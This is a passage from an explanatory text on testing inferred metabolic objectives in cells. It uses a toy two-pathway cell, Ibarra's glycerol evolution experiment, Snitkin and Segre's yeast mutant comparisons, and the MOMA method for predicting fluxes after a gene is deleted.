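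The glycerol experiment is a particularly good answer to Gould and Lewontin. When the original *E. coli* grew more slowly than the model predicted, a defender of the model could say that it had not yet adapted to glycerol. Gould and Lewontin complained about this kind of excuse, but Ibarra and his colleagues tested it by letting the bacteria evolve, which could have shown that it was wrong.

An inferred objective predicts something new if we keep it fixed and change the conditions. Suppose we observe the imaginary cell only when it can take in 10 units of food. "It sends two thirds of its food through F" summarises the measurements perfectly, but is wrong when only 4 units are available. "It maximises growth" correctly predicts that the cell will then use only R. We also need to know independently how much enzyme each pathway needs, because otherwise we could adjust those amounts to fit the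 new data.

Some new conditions don't distinguish between objectives. An objective that weights R three times as heavily as F, instead of twice, predicts the same fluxes as growth at every food level. The predictions differ if R's enzyme requirement per unit of flux falls to 1.25. Growth is then highest with R at 6.67 and F at 3.33, whereas the other objective is highest with R alone. An experimenter would have to change the enzymes, perhaps by mutation, to find out which objective is right.

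Deleting a gene also changes the conditions. Snitkin and Segre (2008) compared predictions with measured fluxes in 13 yeast mutants, each missing one gene, and found that accuracy depended considerably on the objective. A newly engineered mutant has had no time to evolve, so it may not maximise growth even if its ancestors did. A method called MOMA therefore assumes that the mutant stays as close as possible to its old fluxes, by minimising the sum of the squared changes. If we delete route R from the imaginary cell and count all four fluxes in its table, MOMA predicts that F rises to 8.89 and growth falls to 4.44. Maximising growth would raise F to 10 and growth to 5. The mutant's growth might start at 4.44 and evolve towards 5, much as *E. coli* did on glycerol.
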